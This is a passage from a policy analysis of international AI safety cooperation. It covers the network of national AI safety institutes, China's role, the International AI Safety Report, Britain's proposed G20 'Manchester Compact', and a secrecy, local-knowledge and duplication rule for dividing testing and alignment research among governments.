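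Two countries that already trust each other can share more than all ten Network members can, and can start sooner. They don't both have to be members, as the UK's joint statement with Germany shows. But connecting every pair of members would take 45 agreements, and a country with few secrets or specialists to offer would be invited into few of them. Two-country agreements therefore suit sensitive findings, while common methods should go through the Network so that Kenya receives them at the same time as Australia.

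### China and the International AI Safety Report

China is not a member of the Network. CEPA counts it among the countries that have set up institutes since 2024, along with Germany, Brazil and Israel. In February 2025 Chinese organisations presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. The Association brings together universities, laboratories and a government research institute. Because it is not a single public agency with its own testers, it is harder for a foreign government to know whom to contact about a dangerous model.

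Members can test Chinese open-weight models without China's help, and the British and American institutes have done so. They can't test a model that a Chinese company keeps on its own servers, or ask the company to repair a safeguard before release. This matters because the best open-weight models are Chinese, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is public.

Countries have good reasons not to share everything. A detailed test of hacking ability could help a rival state build better attack tools, and the American government sees the Network partly as a way to counter authoritarian influence. Warnings require much less trust, because they can name the model and the kind of danger without including the test questions. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the UK institute, told CEPA he could imagine sharing a warning with China about a model that might help someone build a biological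 weapon. Methods for securing open-weight models against tampering would also be safe to share, because each side benefits if the other's models are harder to misuse.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, already involves Chinese experts. Thirty countries, including China, nominated members of the panel that advised on the first edition, published in January 2025. The report summarises the scientific evidence and makes no policy recommendations, according to the Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025). This helps governments with opposing policies accept the same summary of the evidence.

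The report can't replace testing, since it relies on published work and its writers can't examine unreleased models. A yearly edition is also slow for this field, and two updates came out within ten months of the first edition. The report is most useful to governments without a large institute of their own, which can use it to check a company's or an ally's claims against the wider evidence. The United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI, and the panel and the report's writers would save effort by dividing the subjects between them.

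### Britain's plan for the G20

The G20, a group of large economies, includes China, India and Brazil as well as most members of the Network. Britain takes over its presidency in 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, relays a Politico report that the prime minister wants to present Britain as an honest broker. In November Burnham named the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office lists its four aims:

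- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of the UK institute, which was to publish details of new international standards before G20 leaders met in Miami in December 2026. The offer would help countries that have no testers. It would also add to the workload of about a hundred specialists, so the government should say how much of their time it is offering.

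The United States opposes new international bodies for AI, and in September it planned to ask G20 countries not to create any (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Canada wanted more weight on public trust and safety. The G20 ministers who met in North Carolina that month then called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". Their statement encourages members to advance the measurement of AI, but it includes no common safety tests and no duty to report incidents.

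The G20 can't compel its members, so American opposition would probably block a new inspectorate, but much of the compact could work without one. Each government could name an office to receive reports of serious AI incidents, promise to warn the others within, say, three days, and publish test results in a common format. National institutes would do the checking, and the Network could write the format. The aim that AI should do what people want is much harder to put into an agreement, because nobody can reliably show that a model meets it. Governments could only promise to fund research on that aim.

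### A rule for dividing the work

A government can decide where a task belongs by asking about secrecy, then local knowledge, then the cost of duplication.

- **Secrecy.** Would sharing the details with all ten members help an attacker or expose intelligence? If so, one government or a few close allies should do the work and give the others the conclusion. This question comes first because nobody can undo a leak.
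- **Local knowledge.** Does a good result depend on one country's language, laws or infrastructure? Then that country should lead the work and run the models itself.
- **Cost of duplication.** How much would another team add, and what would it cost? Two or three teams should repeat cheap tests as a check. For expensive work, countries should share the cost or rely on one team.

| Task | Need for secrecy | Local knowledge | Cost of duplication | Where it belongs |
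|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological testing | High | Low | High | Two or three governments, which warn the rest |
| Multilingual testing | Mostly low | High | Low | Each country for its own languages, with common tasks |
| Evaluation methods | Low | Low | Low, and repetition is useful | The Network |
| Alignment research | Mostly low | Low | High | A joint fund, with researchers in many countries |

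**Biological testing** should stay with governments that have secure laboratories and subject experts. At least two should test the most worrying models, because a wrong result could be disastrous if it missed a real danger, or could delay useful medicine if it was a false alarm. The other network members need a short statement of which model version the testers examined, how much it might help an attacker, how confident they are, and what would reduce the risk. Laboratory trials with harmless stand-ins are less security-sensitive, so a wider group of countries could fund them jointly. A trial large enough to detect a moderate effect may be too expensive for one small programme.

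**Multilingual testing** should start from one shared set of tasks, which native speakers translate and extend with local examples. Each country should run the tests itself and check the automated judge in its own language. That takes less work than it may seem. If a judge disagrees with people about 23% of the time, measuring that rate to within 5 percentage points takes

1.96² × 0.23 × 0.77 / 0.05² ≈ 272

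transcripts. One reviewer who checks 20 a day could finish in three weeks, though a second person should check a sample, because reviewers disagree too. Prompts about weapons are an exception to the openness, and only cleared staff should translate them.

The Network is the natural place to work on evaluation methods. Before recommending a new method, it could require two institutes to apply it independently. If their results differ by more than the margin of error, the instructions aren't clear enough. After its guidance on agents, the Network should next cover how to interpret results. Members could start with what evidence would justify telling hospitals to change their defences, which they could answer without agreeing on when to block a release.

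**Alignment research** needs many different ideas, and most of it can be public. The Singapore Consensus also singles out work that rivals gain from sharing. A joint fund suits alignment research better than a joint laboratory, because a mathematician in Toronto and an economist at Yale can both take part without moving. The Alignment Project already works this way, with money from Canada and Australia as well as Britain. Ten national funds would each review many of the same proposals, and several might pay for the same popular idea while nobody paid for an unusual one. The Network focuses on measurement, so willing governments should run the joint fund separately and let others join later. Projects that use an unreleased model would still need a secure national site.
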